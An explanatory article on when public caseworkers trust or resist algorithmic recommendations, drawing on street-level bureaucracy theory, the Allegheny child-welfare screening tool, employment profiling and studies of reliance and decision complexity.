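# Simple and complex decisions: when caseworkers trust algorithmic recommendations and when they resist them

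## What do caseworkers decide, and what does an algorithm add?

Caseworkers are public employees who assess individual clients and decide on their benefits, services or obligations. They may decide whether a report about a child warrants an investigation, which programme an unemployed person should join, or whether a family qualifies for a payment. Agencies in several countries now give caseworkers decision-support software that supplies a score, category or recommendation but leaves the decision to them. Many studies suggest that caseworkers welcome such tools for decisions they regard as simple and resist them for decisions they regard as complex. This pattern mostly describes what caseworkers think of the tools. Showing whether they follow the tools, and whether their clients end up better off, requires separate evidence.

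### Street-level bureaucrats and their discretion

The political scientist Michael Lipsky called such staff street-level bureaucrats, a term researchers still use. *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1969) defines them as people who constantly deal with citizens in their regular work, act fairly independently inside a bureaucracy, and can have a large effect on those citizens' lives. The original examples were police officers, teachers and lower-court judges, but social workers fit just as well. Lipsky argued that these staff partly make public policy. A legislature can create a benefit, but the habits of the staff who handle the claims help determine who gets it.

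Discretion is the room a caseworker has to choose between lawful courses of action. *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) explains that rules do not remove it, because many situations are too complicated for written instructions to cover and because the public wants officials to respond to individual circumstances, which someone has to judge. Even a long rulebook may leave caseworkers with discretion. American welfare regulations were so long, and changed so often, that nobody could expect staff to apply more than the basic ones.

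Staff can also regain discretion that a reform takes away. In December 1968 the Boston Housing Authority, under federal pressure to racially integrate its projects, told employees to offer applicants places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. Many employees objected. According to Lipsky, they interpreted the exceptions to this rule broadly, told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies, and processed those applicants' files while other files were misplaced. The authority was too busy to check on them.

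Lack of time also gives caseworkers a less deliberate kind of discretion. They are supposed to treat each client individually, but their caseloads force them to process clients in bulk, so they develop shortcuts. Some of these are fair and work tolerably well, while others amount to favouritism or stereotyping. A decision-support tool should therefore be compared with what a hurried caseworker does, which may fall well short of careful judgement of every file. Lipsky thought in 1980 that society was not ready to hand decisions about people to "machines and programmed formats", but he also thought that much of the public's discontent with human decisions was deserved.

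### From a phone call to a screening decision

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a statistical model in its child welfare intake office since August 2016. When someone calls to report suspected abuse or neglect, a call screener records the allegation and the names of the child, the alleged perpetrator and others involved. The screener checks these with the caller and against official records, and adds any other relevant members of the household. The screener then looks up the names in the county's data warehouse and runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses the records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. A risk score is a number that ranks or estimates how likely an outcome is.

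The screener and a supervisor consider the score together with the allegation, then either screen the report in, which opens an investigation, or screen it out. Pennsylvania law leaves that choice to the county for reports categorized as general protective service (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). These reports made up 79 percent of referrals in 2017, according to the department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). If a report is screened in, a different employee investigates it and never sees the score.

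The office makes more than 80 such decisions a day. Before the county had a model, screeners could look up the family's records but could not efficiently read and make sense of all of them. The tool summarizes those records. The screener still has to weigh the caller's account and sometimes a doubt about the caller. *Human vs Machine*, an essay from the British innovation foundation Nesta, describes similar conditions in several London boroughs, where social workers said they had to process 10 to 15 cases a day from phone calls, old case notes and whatever they could learn by ringing the family or other professionals.

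### From registration to a support programme

An employment office faces a longer decision with more possible answers. When a person registers as unemployed, many public employment services predict how long the person will stay unemployed in order to decide what support to offer, a practice called profiling. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (2021) describes the usual design, in which the service sorts people on entry into groups with similar chances of returning to work. A statistical model can do this using past employment and benefit records. The predicted outcome is usually long-term unemployment, which German law defines as more than a year out of work. In the German data used in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025), about 15 percent of the unemployment spells that began between 2010 and 2015 lasted that long.

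*Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making* (Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller, 2021) draws on a workshop with about 35 caseworkers from various services in Denmark and interviews with five who specialised in job placement. Before meeting a jobseeker, the caseworker gathers colleagues' memos, trade union papers and specialists' descriptions of medical conditions. This material may be spread across more than 20 computer systems and organisations. After the meeting, the caseworker chooses a job placement programme and records the decision.

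Caseworkers in these offices guide people through the system and argue for their needs, but they also enforce the law against them. The record presents the decision as one caseworker's even when colleagues and doctors supplied much of the reasoning. Denmark's labour market agency had added a prediction of long-term unemployment for newly unemployed people. Flügge and colleagues found that caseworkers struggled to understand the prediction, and that its value was unclear to both caseworkers and jobseekers.

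### Four kinds of output

An algorithm can give a caseworker a prediction, a category, a recommended action or a default. A prediction estimates an outcome, such as a 40 percent chance that someone will still be unemployed in a year. A category, such as "high risk", covers a range of predictions and omits the differences among them. A recommended action proposes a step, such as opening an investigation. A default goes furthest, because the action goes ahead unless someone with the authority to change it intervenes.

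One tool can produce several kinds of output. Under rules the Allegheny County Department of Human Services described in April 2024, screeners saw a plain number for most reports. If the score was 18 to 20 and the household had at least one child under 16, the screener instead saw the label "high-risk protocol" with no number, and the software preselected "screen in". If the score was 1 to 12 and every child was seven or older, the label was "low-risk protocol" and the software preselected "screen out". Supervisors could override either default and regularly did.

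The form of the output can affect behaviour even when the model stays the same. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared an AI that gave its answer directly with versions that offered analysis or played devil's advocate. The direct recommendation made people less likely to reject good advice, but more likely to accept bad advice. When the AI performed poorly, the analysis version reduced both errors. So caseworkers who appear to resist "algorithms" may instead be resisting defaults, or numbers given without reasons.

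### Why a prediction is not yet advice

Suppose two jobseekers each have a predicted 60 percent chance of long-term unemployment. One lacks a licence that local employers require, and could get it by taking a short course. The other looks after a sick parent and cannot work the hours on offer, so they need a different kind of help.

*On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) makes this point theoretically, using a probabilistic model of a person's underlying states, the measurements available, the possible actions and the outcome. In that model, measurements chosen for how well they predict the outcome are almost never the best ones for choosing an action. Predicting who is likely to struggle can still help an office decide whom to see first, which is a different task from deciding what to do for them.

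A formula in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) makes the gap easy to see. It values a decision about a jobseeker as

$u(y,a) = a \cdot \mathbf{1}\{y \ge t\}$

where $a$ is 1 if the person gets extra help and 0 otherwise, $y$ is the length of unemployment and $t$ is the threshold for counting it as long-term. The office earns a point for each person it helps who was headed for long-term unemployment. Whether the help shortens anyone's unemployment does not enter the formula. An office could score very well on it and leave its clients no better off.

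Someone also has to decide what score should trigger action. That depends partly on capacity, since an office with 500 programme places can accept people further down the ranking than one with 50. It also depends on values. A lower threshold for investigating families identifies more children in danger but puts more innocent parents through an investigation, and data alone can't settle how to weigh these effects.

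Allegheny County's public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the tool's score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. According to the county's 2024 paper, the model specifically estimates the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home in that time. Removal is a reasonable proxy for serious harm, but children also suffer harm that courts never hear about. Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* that outcomes in public services tend to be poorly and inconsistently defined, and that success is hard to define because a client's situation may stabilise and deteriorate several times.

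### Accepting a tool and relying on it

Acceptance is a caseworker's stated willingness to use a tool or be guided by it, which researchers measure with surveys and interviews. Reliance is the extent to which a caseworker's actual decisions follow the tool's output, and an override is a decision that departs from what the tool recommends or implies. Acceptance and reliance can differ. For example, a caseworker who dislikes a tool may still follow it at the end of a long shift. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, note that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do.

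Early figures from Allegheny County illustrate the difference between acceptance and reliance. The evidence about acceptance comes from a survey reported in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2019). Half of the call screeners said they were confident that the tool could assess risk accurately, while the doubters worried that it could not take a family's individual circumstances into account. Between December 2016 and November 2018, staff followed 61 percent of the tool's defaults to screen in, which is evidence about reliance. Neither figure measures how often following the tool was the right decision.

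Appropriate reliance means following an algorithmic tool when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. Two well-known tendencies make this harder. Automation bias is giving a tool's output too much weight because it comes from a machine, and algorithm aversion is rejecting the output even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement.

Nesta describes some invented but plausible cases. In an example of automation bias, a social worker hears that a child has had bruises on her arms and legs for three weeks, sees a low risk rating, and takes no action despite her misgivings. Another social worker never opens the tool's briefing because she resents the tool and trusts her 15 years of experience more. This looks like algorithm aversion, provided the tool's risk ratings are more accurate than her judgment. In a further case, the rating is low, but the mother sounds so disturbed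 on the phone that the social worker suspects acute psychosis and escalates. An override alone is therefore not evidence of aversion, since this one is sensible: a statistical model would be unlikely to pick up something so rare.

### Why the rate of agreement says little

Suppose a tool recommends yes or no in 100 cases and is right in 80. Worker A follows it every time. Workers B and C each follow it 80 times and override it 20 times.

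| Worker | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Right advice overridden | Wrong advice overridden | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| B | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| C | 78 | 2 | 2 | 18 | 96 |

B and C both agree with the tool 80 percent of the time, but their results differ. C corrects 18 of the tool's 20 mistakes and introduces two new ones. B corrects ten and introduces ten, so the office would have made just as many mistakes by accepting every recommendation.

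Let $x$ be the number of wrong recommendations among the 80 that a worker follows. The worker then follows $80 - x$ right ones and overrides $20 - x$ wrong ones. In a yes-or-no decision, overriding a wrong answer produces the right one, so the total of correct decisions is $(80 - x) + (20 - x) = 100 - 2x$. Since $x$ can be anything from 0 to 20, a worker who agrees with the tool 80 percent of the time can make anywhere from 60 to 100 correct decisions. Schoeffer and colleagues prove a general result that gives the same range. A worker who picked the 20 overrides at random would average 68 correct decisions, so B has some ability to spot errors, but not enough to beat the tool alone. With more than two options, as in choosing a programme for a jobseeker, the total can be even lower, because a caseworker can reject a bad recommendation and pick something equally bad.

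Agreement is also a weak measure because it counts caseworkers as following the tool even when they would have made the same decision without it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that reliance cannot be inferred when a person's initial decision already matches the advice. When the two differ, researchers can measure how often people who started out wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who started out right keep their decision despite bad advice. To do this, they have to record a decision before showing the advice, then see whether it changes. Many real offices never record that initial decision.

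Offices also have no set of correct answers to check scores against. If a screener dismisses a report, no investigation follows, and the office may never learn whether the score was right. If a jobseeker with a high risk score gets help and finds work in three months, the office cannot tell whether the prediction was wrong or the help worked. Experiments with known answers avoid this problem, but they mostly study people who are not caseworkers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of them used lay people or online crowd workers.

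## What makes a decision simple or complex?

Researchers mean different things by "simple" and "complex" decisions. Some go by the number of facts a caseworker has to consider, while others go by how upsetting the case is or how much harm a mistake could do. Two studies can therefore seem to disagree about algorithms when they looked at different kinds of difficulty.

### Programmed and non-programmed decisions

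In 1960 Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist who studied how organisations make decisions, drew an influential distinction between programmed and non-programmed decisions. A programmed decision recurs, and the organisation has worked out a procedure for it. A non-programmed decision is new, poorly structured and unusually consequential, so someone has to think it through from scratch. Simon saw these as two ends of a continuum.

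A management textbook from OpenStax notes that programmed decisions can be fairly complex, as long as the manager knows the criteria or can estimate them reasonably well. For example, calculating a pension for someone who worked for nine employers in three countries may take dozens of rules, but the pension office knows all of them.

An organisation can also impose a procedure without making the decision any easier to get right. The Boston Housing Authority did this with its rule about vacancies, and staff soon found ways around it.

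Researchers still use Simon's categories. *Artificial intelligence, types of decisions, and street-level bureaucrats* (Wang, Xie and Li, 2024) uses them to classify decisions in a survey experiment. One drawback is that the non-programmed category combines novelty, lack of structure and serious consequences. If people respond differently to programmed and non-programmed decisions, it may be hard to tell which of these features caused the difference.

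### Which tasks suit machines

Justin Bullock, a scholar of public administration, applied a similar idea to artificial intelligence in a theoretical article in 2019. Université Laval's *L'intelligence artificielle dans l'administration publique* summarises his argument that using discretion takes intelligence, because officials have to consider situations that may be complicated and uncertain. People can do this, but they make errors and have biases. Machines can now do some of the same mental work, so whether a person or a machine should do it depends on the task.

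Bullock concludes that tasks with little complexity and uncertainty suit automation best, and that tasks with a lot of both should stay with people. Bullock also concludes that automating the first kind might reduce favouritism and discrimination. In Bullock's examples, technology restricts and automates discretion in work such as detecting red-light violations and processing student loan applications. Firefighters and police officers, who face complex and uncertain situations, keep their discretion, and technology may help them use it.

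The advice is clearest when complexity and uncertainty go together, but they don't always. The pension calculation is complex but involves little uncertainty. A screener deciding whether to believe an anonymous caller may have only two or three facts to consider and no way of checking them. Software would probably help much more with the pension calculation than with the screener's decision.

A decision can also be difficult but involve little discretion, depending on how discretion is defined. *Artificial discretion as a tool of governance* treats discretion as carrying out tasks that require nontrivial decisions. If discretion instead means a choice between lawful courses of action, the pension office has almost none, because only one amount is correct, but working out that amount is still hard.

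### Five kinds of difficulty

The easiest way to measure a decision's complexity is to count the factors to weigh. In *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023) reviewed 127 articles with experiments on people making decisions with AI. They used Robert Wood's framework, which measures a task's complexity by how many distinct pieces of information it needs, how many steps it takes, and whether either changes along the way. Most of the experimental tasks needed a small or medium amount of information, so they may be a poor guide to decisions in child protection cases.

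More factors to weigh could make people either more or less likely to rely on an AI. Salimzadeh and colleagues point out that someone with too much information may need more help from an AI, but may also find its errors harder to spot and so rely on it too much. This over-reliance is almost the opposite of the resistance that many studies of caseworkers describe.

Missing or uncertain information also makes a decision harder. More computing power does not help if an important fact never reached the office. A caseworker can sometimes find it out by phoning a doctor or asking the client another question, but a model that scores existing records can use only what those records contain.

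Conflict between values also makes a decision complex. A caseworker may know all the relevant facts and still have to choose between a child's safety and a family's privacy. Anastasopoulos (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion*, asks which administrative decisions must stay under human control because they involve fairness, equity or rights. Some of these decisions will look simple. Stopping a benefit because a form arrived a day late only requires comparing two dates, but it can be unfair to someone who was in hospital.

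Emotional or psychological content can also make a decision complex. In *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms*, Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues (2022) varied emotional and technical complexity separately in two experiments with 1,822 Americans. Participants imagined that they and their spouse had agreed to divorce, then read that either an experienced judge or a fully automated system would decide the case. In the simple version, the couple shared costs and property equally. The technically complex version added details such as unequal shares, a mortgage and an inheritance, and the emotionally complex version added details such as the spouse's mental health problems. The researchers intended these additions to leave the outcome unchanged.

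Participants rated the two complex versions as equally complicated, but only the emotional one made them trust the algorithm less than in the simple case. In the second experiment, both kinds of complexity reduced trust in the human judge.

These effects were small compared with the general preference for a human. In both experiments, average trust was about 6.6 out of 9 for the human judge and 5.7 for the algorithm. The kind of complexity did not significantly change the gap between the human judge and the algorithm in people's willingness to take the case to court. The participants were members of the public imagining a machine that replaces a judge, so caseworkers might react differently to a tool that only advises them. Still, two cases with the same complexity rating produced different levels of trust, so a single rating can leave out differences that affect trust.

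The last kind is the stakes, or how much harm a wrong decision could do. High stakes don't in themselves make a decision harder to work out, though they may make people more careful. Salimzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not account well for stakes. They also found that the most complex tasks in their review generally carried higher risks, so a simple comparison of those tasks with easier ones cannot separate the effect of complexity from the effect of stakes.

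The number of possible answers is a poor guide to any of the five. *Impacts of machine learning on work* treats that number separately from the regularity of the rules that lead to an answer. One of its examples is parole, where a judge has only two options.

### Three decisions compared

Caseworkers decide, for example, whether to refund a client's travel cost, whether to call someone on certified sick leave to a meeting about returning to work, and whether to investigate a report about a child. Typical cases of these three decisions might compare as follows.

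| | Refunding a travel cost | Calling a sick-listed person to a meeting | Screening a report about a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors to weigh | Few: the fare, the date and the reason for the trip | Several: the illness, the time off work and the employer's plans | Many: the allegation, the family's history and each child's age |
| Missing or uncertain information | Little, if there is a receipt | Some, because recovery is hard to predict | A lot, because nobody has yet visited the home |
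| Conflict between values | Little | Some: an early return to work against time to recover | Strong: the child's safety against the family's privacy |
| Emotional content | Little | Depends on the illness | High |
| Stakes | Low | Usually moderate | Very high |

In every row, the refund is the simplest decision and the child report is the most complex. This helps explain why people find it natural to use one word for all five kinds of difficulty, although individual cases follow this pattern less consistently.

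A decision's stakes don't determine how complex it is. If a hospital reports that a two-year-old has burns and that the father has admitted causing them, the screener should obviously open an investigation. That decision is simple even though a child's life may depend on it. A travel refund can be harder to decide. Suppose a jobseeker claims six euros for a trip to attend an interview and visit a sister, but travelled on a monthly pass bought for another purpose. Although very little depends on the answer, two caseworkers could argue at length about how much of the fare to refund.

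### Complex tasks and complex cases

Task complexity is how complex a type of decision is in general. Case complexity is how complex one client's situation is within that type. Screening child reports is a complex task, but the report from the hospital is a simple case.

The distinction matters for a rule like Bullock's, which sorts work by task. Processing student loans may be simple on average, but if an applicant has had no contact with her parents for five years and the form requires their income, someone has to decide how to handle the missing information. An office that automates the whole task because most applications are easy will also automate this one unless it can identify it, and sometimes the record contains nothing that shows the case is unusual.

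Experiments can vary complexity between tasks or between cases of the same type. Nagtegaal (2021), in *The impact of using algorithms for managerial decisions*, compared management practices of low and high complexity. Yalcin and colleagues used only divorce cases and varied the details.

A difference between types of task may not hold between cases of the same type. Caseworkers might like software for refunds and dislike it for child protection because refund software makes fewer mistakes, or because child protection staff have different training. Neither explanation implies that a child protection screener will ignore the algorithm's score more often when a report is unusually complex. To test that, researchers have to compare simpler and more complex reports within the same office.

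### How researchers measure complexity

The simplest method is for the researcher to label decisions as low or high in complexity, as Nagtegaal did. Labels make an experiment easy to run, but the people who do the work may disagree with them, and a label does not specify which of the five difficulties it refers to. Counting pieces of information and steps is more explicit but still requires judgement. Salimzadeh and colleagues went through 30 articles before settling on their counting rules. A count also gives a client's postcode the same weight as a suicide attempt, because each is one piece of information.

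Researchers can instead ask the worker to rate the case's complexity. This captures what the worker finds difficult, which may be what affects how they use a tool. But a new caseworker may rate a case as complex when an experienced colleague would find it routine. Ratings can also depend on who will make the decision. In the second experiment by Yalcin and colleagues, people rated the simple divorce as more complicated when a human judge would handle it than when an algorithm would. One of the two rating questions asked how complicated the case would be for that judge, which may explain the difference.

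When a team makes the decision, researchers can time its discussion. A long discussion may well mean the case is hard, but it may also reflect high stakes, a talkative supervisor or a light workload. A short one could mean the team was in a hurry.

Words of doubt in case notes, such as "unclear" or "possibly", come closer to measuring uncertainty, but caseworkers may also choose their wording for other reasons. One may sound certain because an appeal tribunal could read the file later, and another may write "possibly" out of habit.

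Discussion time and notes are also less reliable as measures of complexity if the team has already seen the algorithm's output. A team that expects a high risk score and sees a low one may discuss the case for longer and record more doubt in the notes, so the case will look complex partly because the team disagreed with the tool. A researcher who then finds more overrides in "complex" cases could conclude that complexity led to the disagreement when the disagreement made the cases look complex. Measuring complexity before the team sees the score avoids this, but ratings, discussion times and notes all miss complexity that nobody on the team noticed.

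### Does automation reduce discretion less in complex work?

If complexity limits what software can take over, caseworkers should keep more discretion in complex fields. *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion* (Putri and Syahrina, 2026) looks for this difference in 21 empirical studies published between 2020 and 2025. It sorts the studies by sector and classifies the software by how much it does without staff.

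| Sector | Studies | Typical role of the software | Effect on staff discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare and public health | 13 | Suggests a decision | Reduced |
| Employment services | 4 | Acts unless staff intervene | Reduced most |
| Permits and other administration | 2 | Suggests a decision | Mostly supported, partly reduced |
| Policing | 1 | Supplies information | Largely unchanged |
| Courts | 1 | Suggests a decision | Mostly supported, partly reduced |

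Putri and Syahrina attribute much of the variation to how standardised the decisions already were. Employment offices sort people into categories, which is easy to automate, while welfare decisions depend more on personal circumstances. Welfare staff often used discretion only for exceptional cases, such as conflicting records or unusual eligibility conditions.

The evidence for this explanation is fairly weak. The review did not measure how complex the decisions in each study were, and it inferred much of this from the sector, although a sector contains both easy and hard decisions. The Danish job placement decisions that Flügge and colleagues studied were pieced together from scattered records and hardly sound standardised. Discretion also shrank in welfare, despite its complexity.

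The four employment studies did not all agree either. In Poland, caseworkers overrode the software in fewer than 4 percent of cases. Caseworkers in Portugal kept much more discretion, but that may be because their system was poor. It was immature and used data from 2009 and 2010.

The policing result comes from one study of AI advice in Dutch national security, and the review's comparison also lists that study under welfare. Bullock, Young and Wang (2020) also found no steady pattern when they compared health insurance auditing with policing. In their analysis, AI's effect on discretion does not consistently rise or fall as an organisation moves from face-to-face work towards automated systems.

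Keeping discretion does not necessarily lead to better decisions. In the court study, paralegals used software to help prepare cases, and judges could disregard the drafts. Putri and Syahrina say this mostly supported discretion. Yet the paralegals correctly identified the judges' decisions 67 percent of the time without the software and only 48 percent with it.

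## Do professionals accept algorithms more readily for simple decisions?

The most recent study to ask caseworkers about this comes from Germany. In *Are case managers willing to entrust counseling tasks to artificial intelligence?*, Dietz, Osiander and colleagues (2025) theorise that case managers' willingness to leave counselling tasks to AI decision support depends on how much discretion a task involves, how prominent contact with the client is, and what the case manager thinks of technology.

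The first two factors can vary independently, but the word "simple" covers both. Explaining to a client why the law sets her payment at a certain amount involves a lot of contact and almost no discretion. Choosing from the files which of two jobseekers gets the last place on a welding course involves discretion but no contact. A case manager who values conversation might keep the first task and hand the second to software, while one who values judgement might do the opposite. Both could tell a researcher that they want to keep the "complex" work.

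The third factor, attitudes to technology, could make services differ in how readily they accept algorithms even when their work is equally complex. Older experiments avoid this problem by showing the same people both simple and complex decisions, or by assigning the decisions at random. But most use only one broad contrast between simple and complex decisions, so they can't separate the effects of discretion and client contact.

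### What public employees consider fair

Nagtegaal ran two survey experiments, with 109 Dutch and 126 British public employees, to measure procedural justice, which is how fair people think a decision process is, regardless of the result. According to Université Laval's *La perception des agents publics au sujet de la justice procédurale*, the simple decisions included setting an employee's daily expense allowance, and the complex ones included appraising an employee's performance. Each Dutch participant rated a simple and a complex scenario with the same arrangement of manager and algorithm, while the British participants rated every arrangement.

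For the simple decisions, participants thought the process was fairer when an algorithm decided. They saw managers as subjective and biased, and algorithms as objective. For the complex decisions, they preferred a manager, with or without an algorithm, to an algorithm alone.

This is probably the clearest evidence that public employees accept algorithms more readily for simple decisions, but the resistance was to replacing the manager. Nagtegaal reports that adding an algorithm to a manager's decision can make a complex process seem fairer. Université Laval gives a more cautious account, in which the combination improves perceived fairness in simple situations and does not reduce it in complex ones. Neither account suggests that employees object to algorithmic advice in complex work. The results for the combination are more relevant to decision-support tools than those for the algorithm alone.

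The participants were also judging decisions about employees like themselves, and an employee who suspects her manager of favouritism has a personal reason to want a machine to set her allowance. A caseworker deciding a stranger's claim doesn't have that reason, and she may consider herself less biased than her manager. The participants all worked in office and customer service jobs, so child protection staff might answer differently.

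### More willing, with less discretion

Wang and colleagues ran a survey experiment on street-level bureaucrats, using Simon's distinction between programmed and non-programmed decisions. They compared the effects of AI and humans on how much discretion staff felt they had, how meaningful they thought the work was for clients, and how willing they were to implement the decision. AI made staff feel they had less discretion but also made them more willing to implement the decision.

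That combination is surprising if staff resist tools mainly because tools take away their discretion. Perhaps they find a decision easier to defend when a computer produced it. They may also see less point in objecting. Either way, a caseworker can be willing to carry out a recommendation that she thinks is mediocre.

AI increased staff's willingness, and their sense that the work was meaningful to clients, more for programmed decisions than for non-programmed ones. But it also reduced their perceived discretion more for programmed decisions, so it is hard to explain their willingness by discretion alone.

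These findings fit the claim that staff accept AI more readily for simple decisions, but they don't establish that staff resist it for complex ones. Suppose AI raised average willingness by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale for programmed decisions and by 0.2 points for non-programmed ones. Staff would then favor AI for both, though more strongly for programmed decisions. Non-programmed decisions also tended to raise willingness in their own right, so a fair test has to compare AI with a human within each type.

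### Court users and an algorithmic judge

Yalcin and colleagues separated emotional from technical complexity in their divorce experiments. They recruited 608 American adults for the first experiment and 1,214 for the second through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for online tasks. The participants answered as potential court users, not as judges or caseworkers.

The extra distrust of the algorithm in emotional cases was tiny. The difference in how case type affected trust in the human and algorithmic judges explained about 1 percent of the remaining variation in trust in the first experiment, 0.5 percent in the second, and 0.3 percent when the researchers pooled these data with a third study, for 3,039 participants in all. Whether the judge was a human or an algorithm explained about 7 percent.

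Participants' willingness to take the case to court depended far more on whether a human judge or an algorithm would decide it. In the first experiment, their willingness averaged 8.4 out of 11 with the judge and 5.6 with the algorithm, even though they expected the algorithm to be faster and cheaper. The difference is about one standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's answers vary, which social scientists generally consider large.

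Complexity also made people less willing to go to court in general. In the first experiment, average willingness was 7.6 for the simple divorce, 6.7 for the emotionally complex one and 6.8 for the technically complex one. The drop did not differ significantly between the human and the algorithm. If researchers had asked only about the algorithm, they might have seen the same drop and attributed it to distrust of machines. Researchers who survey caseworkers could make the same mistake if they don't also ask how staff would feel about a colleague's advice on the same cases.

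*AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), a study of benefits systems that use language models, found a similar divide between simple and complex tasks. Participants were comfortable with AI for straightforward tasks such as gathering objective criteria, but preferred human caseworkers for complex matters such as deciding eligibility. They had no evidence comparing the accuracy of the two. Some assumed caseworkers were more accurate, while others thought caseworkers were inconsistent and AI would apply the rules more uniformly.

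### Why harder tasks can increase reliance

Laboratory studies often find the opposite of what the surveys suggest. For *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) ran three online experiments with 1,500 people in total. Participants estimated how many people were in a photograph of a crowd, received advice, and then answered again. A label attributed the advice either to an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or to the average guess of 5,000 other people. In the first two experiments, the advice was always the correct number, so only the label differed.

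The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

Someone who first guesses 100, sees advice of 200 and changes the answer to 130 has given the advice a weight of 0.3. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and a weight of 1 means adopting it completely.

In the first experiment, participants gave algorithmic advice about 0.11 more weight than advice from the crowd when the photograph was easy. When the photograph was hard, the difference was almost 0.04 larger. The increase was nearly the same in the other two experiments. In the second, participants gave algorithmic advice extra weight only when the photograph was hard.

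However, difficulty mostly made people rely more on advice, whether it came from a crowd or an algorithm. In the first experiment, moving from an easy to a hard photograph raised the weight people gave the crowd's advice by about 0.13 and the weight they gave the algorithm's by about 0.17.

In the third experiment, half of the advice was double the true number. Participants gave this bad advice less weight, and the drop was slightly larger for the algorithm (about 0.14) than for the crowd (about 0.11).

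In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) let people compare their own ability with an algorithm's. In one experiment, 55 psychology undergraduates classified mammograms as cancerous or normal. In three others, students judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. The researchers told all the students that the algorithm was right 70 percent of the time. Without help, most students did better than that on the easier images but little better than chance on the harder ones, so the best strategy was to follow the algorithm only on the harder ones.

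The students did roughly this, but not enough. On the harder mammograms, the recommendation raised their accuracy by 13 percentage points to 59 percent, but they would have reached 70 percent by following it every time. In a later experiment, 162 students saw the recommendation only if they asked for it and waited a second. They asked on about 8 percent of the easier dot images. On the harder ones, students who had practised on hard images beforehand asked 40 percent of the time, and those who hadn't asked 30 percent of the time.

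In the last experiment, the researchers told some students that they could get 70 percent of the harder images right by using the algorithm. Those students asked for it on 56 percent of the harder images, compared with 47 percent for students who weren't told, a difference that could be due to chance. Some students said they wanted to compete against the algorithm, and others may have wanted to improve at the task. Caseworkers who take pride in their judgement may well have the same motives.

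The experiments by Liang and colleagues also made it easier to judge when to rely on the algorithm than it would be in an office. The students knew how accurate the algorithm was, and in training they learned after each image whether they had been right. A child protection screener rarely gets such feedback. The algorithm was equally accurate on easy and hard images, whereas a case that is hard for a caseworker may also be hard for a statistical model, especially if both lack the same crucial fact.

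In *Guided By AI* (2024), people exploring data with a visual tool used AI suggestions 57 percent of the time on the hard version of a task and 50 percent on the easy one. The suggestions were less accurate on the hard version, so better advice can't explain the extra reliance. The effect was small, and only about 3 percent of the suggestions accepted in the hard group were irrelevant, compared with 1.5 percent in the easy group.

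Not all laboratory studies agree. Bogert and colleagues acknowledge that earlier experiments using the same method found either that difficulty had no effect on people's preference for algorithmic advice or that people relied on algorithms less as tasks got harder. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers often leave task difficulty out when they measure appropriate reliance, so there is less evidence on this than one might expect from the number of studies.

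### Can both findings be right?

The surveys and the laboratory studies differ in much more than the kind of difficulty.

| Study | Participants | Algorithm's role | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietz and colleagues | German case managers | Supports counselling tasks | Willingness to entrust tasks to it |
| Nagtegaal | 235 public employees | Decides alone or with a manager | Perceived fairness |
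| Wang and colleagues | Street-level bureaucrats | Compared with a human | Perceived discretion, willingness to implement |
| Yalcin and colleagues | 1,822 potential court users | Decides alone | Trust, willingness to go to court |
| Bogert and colleagues | 1,500 online participants | Advises | Change in answer |
| Liang and colleagues | About 310 undergraduates | Advises | Requests for advice, accuracy |

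The surveys and laboratory studies may disagree partly because people in them make different comparisons. In the surveys, people mostly compare an algorithm with a human. In the laboratory, they often choose between an algorithm's advice and their own unaided guess. Suppose a caseworker gives the software's advice a weight of 0.2 in easy cases and 0.3 in hard ones, and gives a colleague's advice 0.1 and 0.6. She prefers the software in easy cases and the colleague in hard ones, as the surveys suggest. She also relies on the software more in hard cases than in easy ones, as the laboratory studies suggest. When no colleague is available, only the second pattern affects her decision.

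Another possible explanation is that people want an algorithm's help when a difficult question has an answer someone could check, but not when the difficulty lies in values or feelings. The number of people in a photograph can be checked, whereas a performance appraisal involves a judgement about what counts as good work. Aaron Schecter, one of the researchers, says in an interview in the University of Georgia's *People may trust computers more than advice from humans* that laypeople also expect computers to be good at counting. The divorce experiments fit this explanation too, since only the emotional details reduced trust in the algorithm.

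*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) allows a rough test by combining 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI to humans only if they think the AI is more capable and see no need to treat the individual case personally. When both conditions held, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations on average. Otherwise they preferred humans by 0.50.

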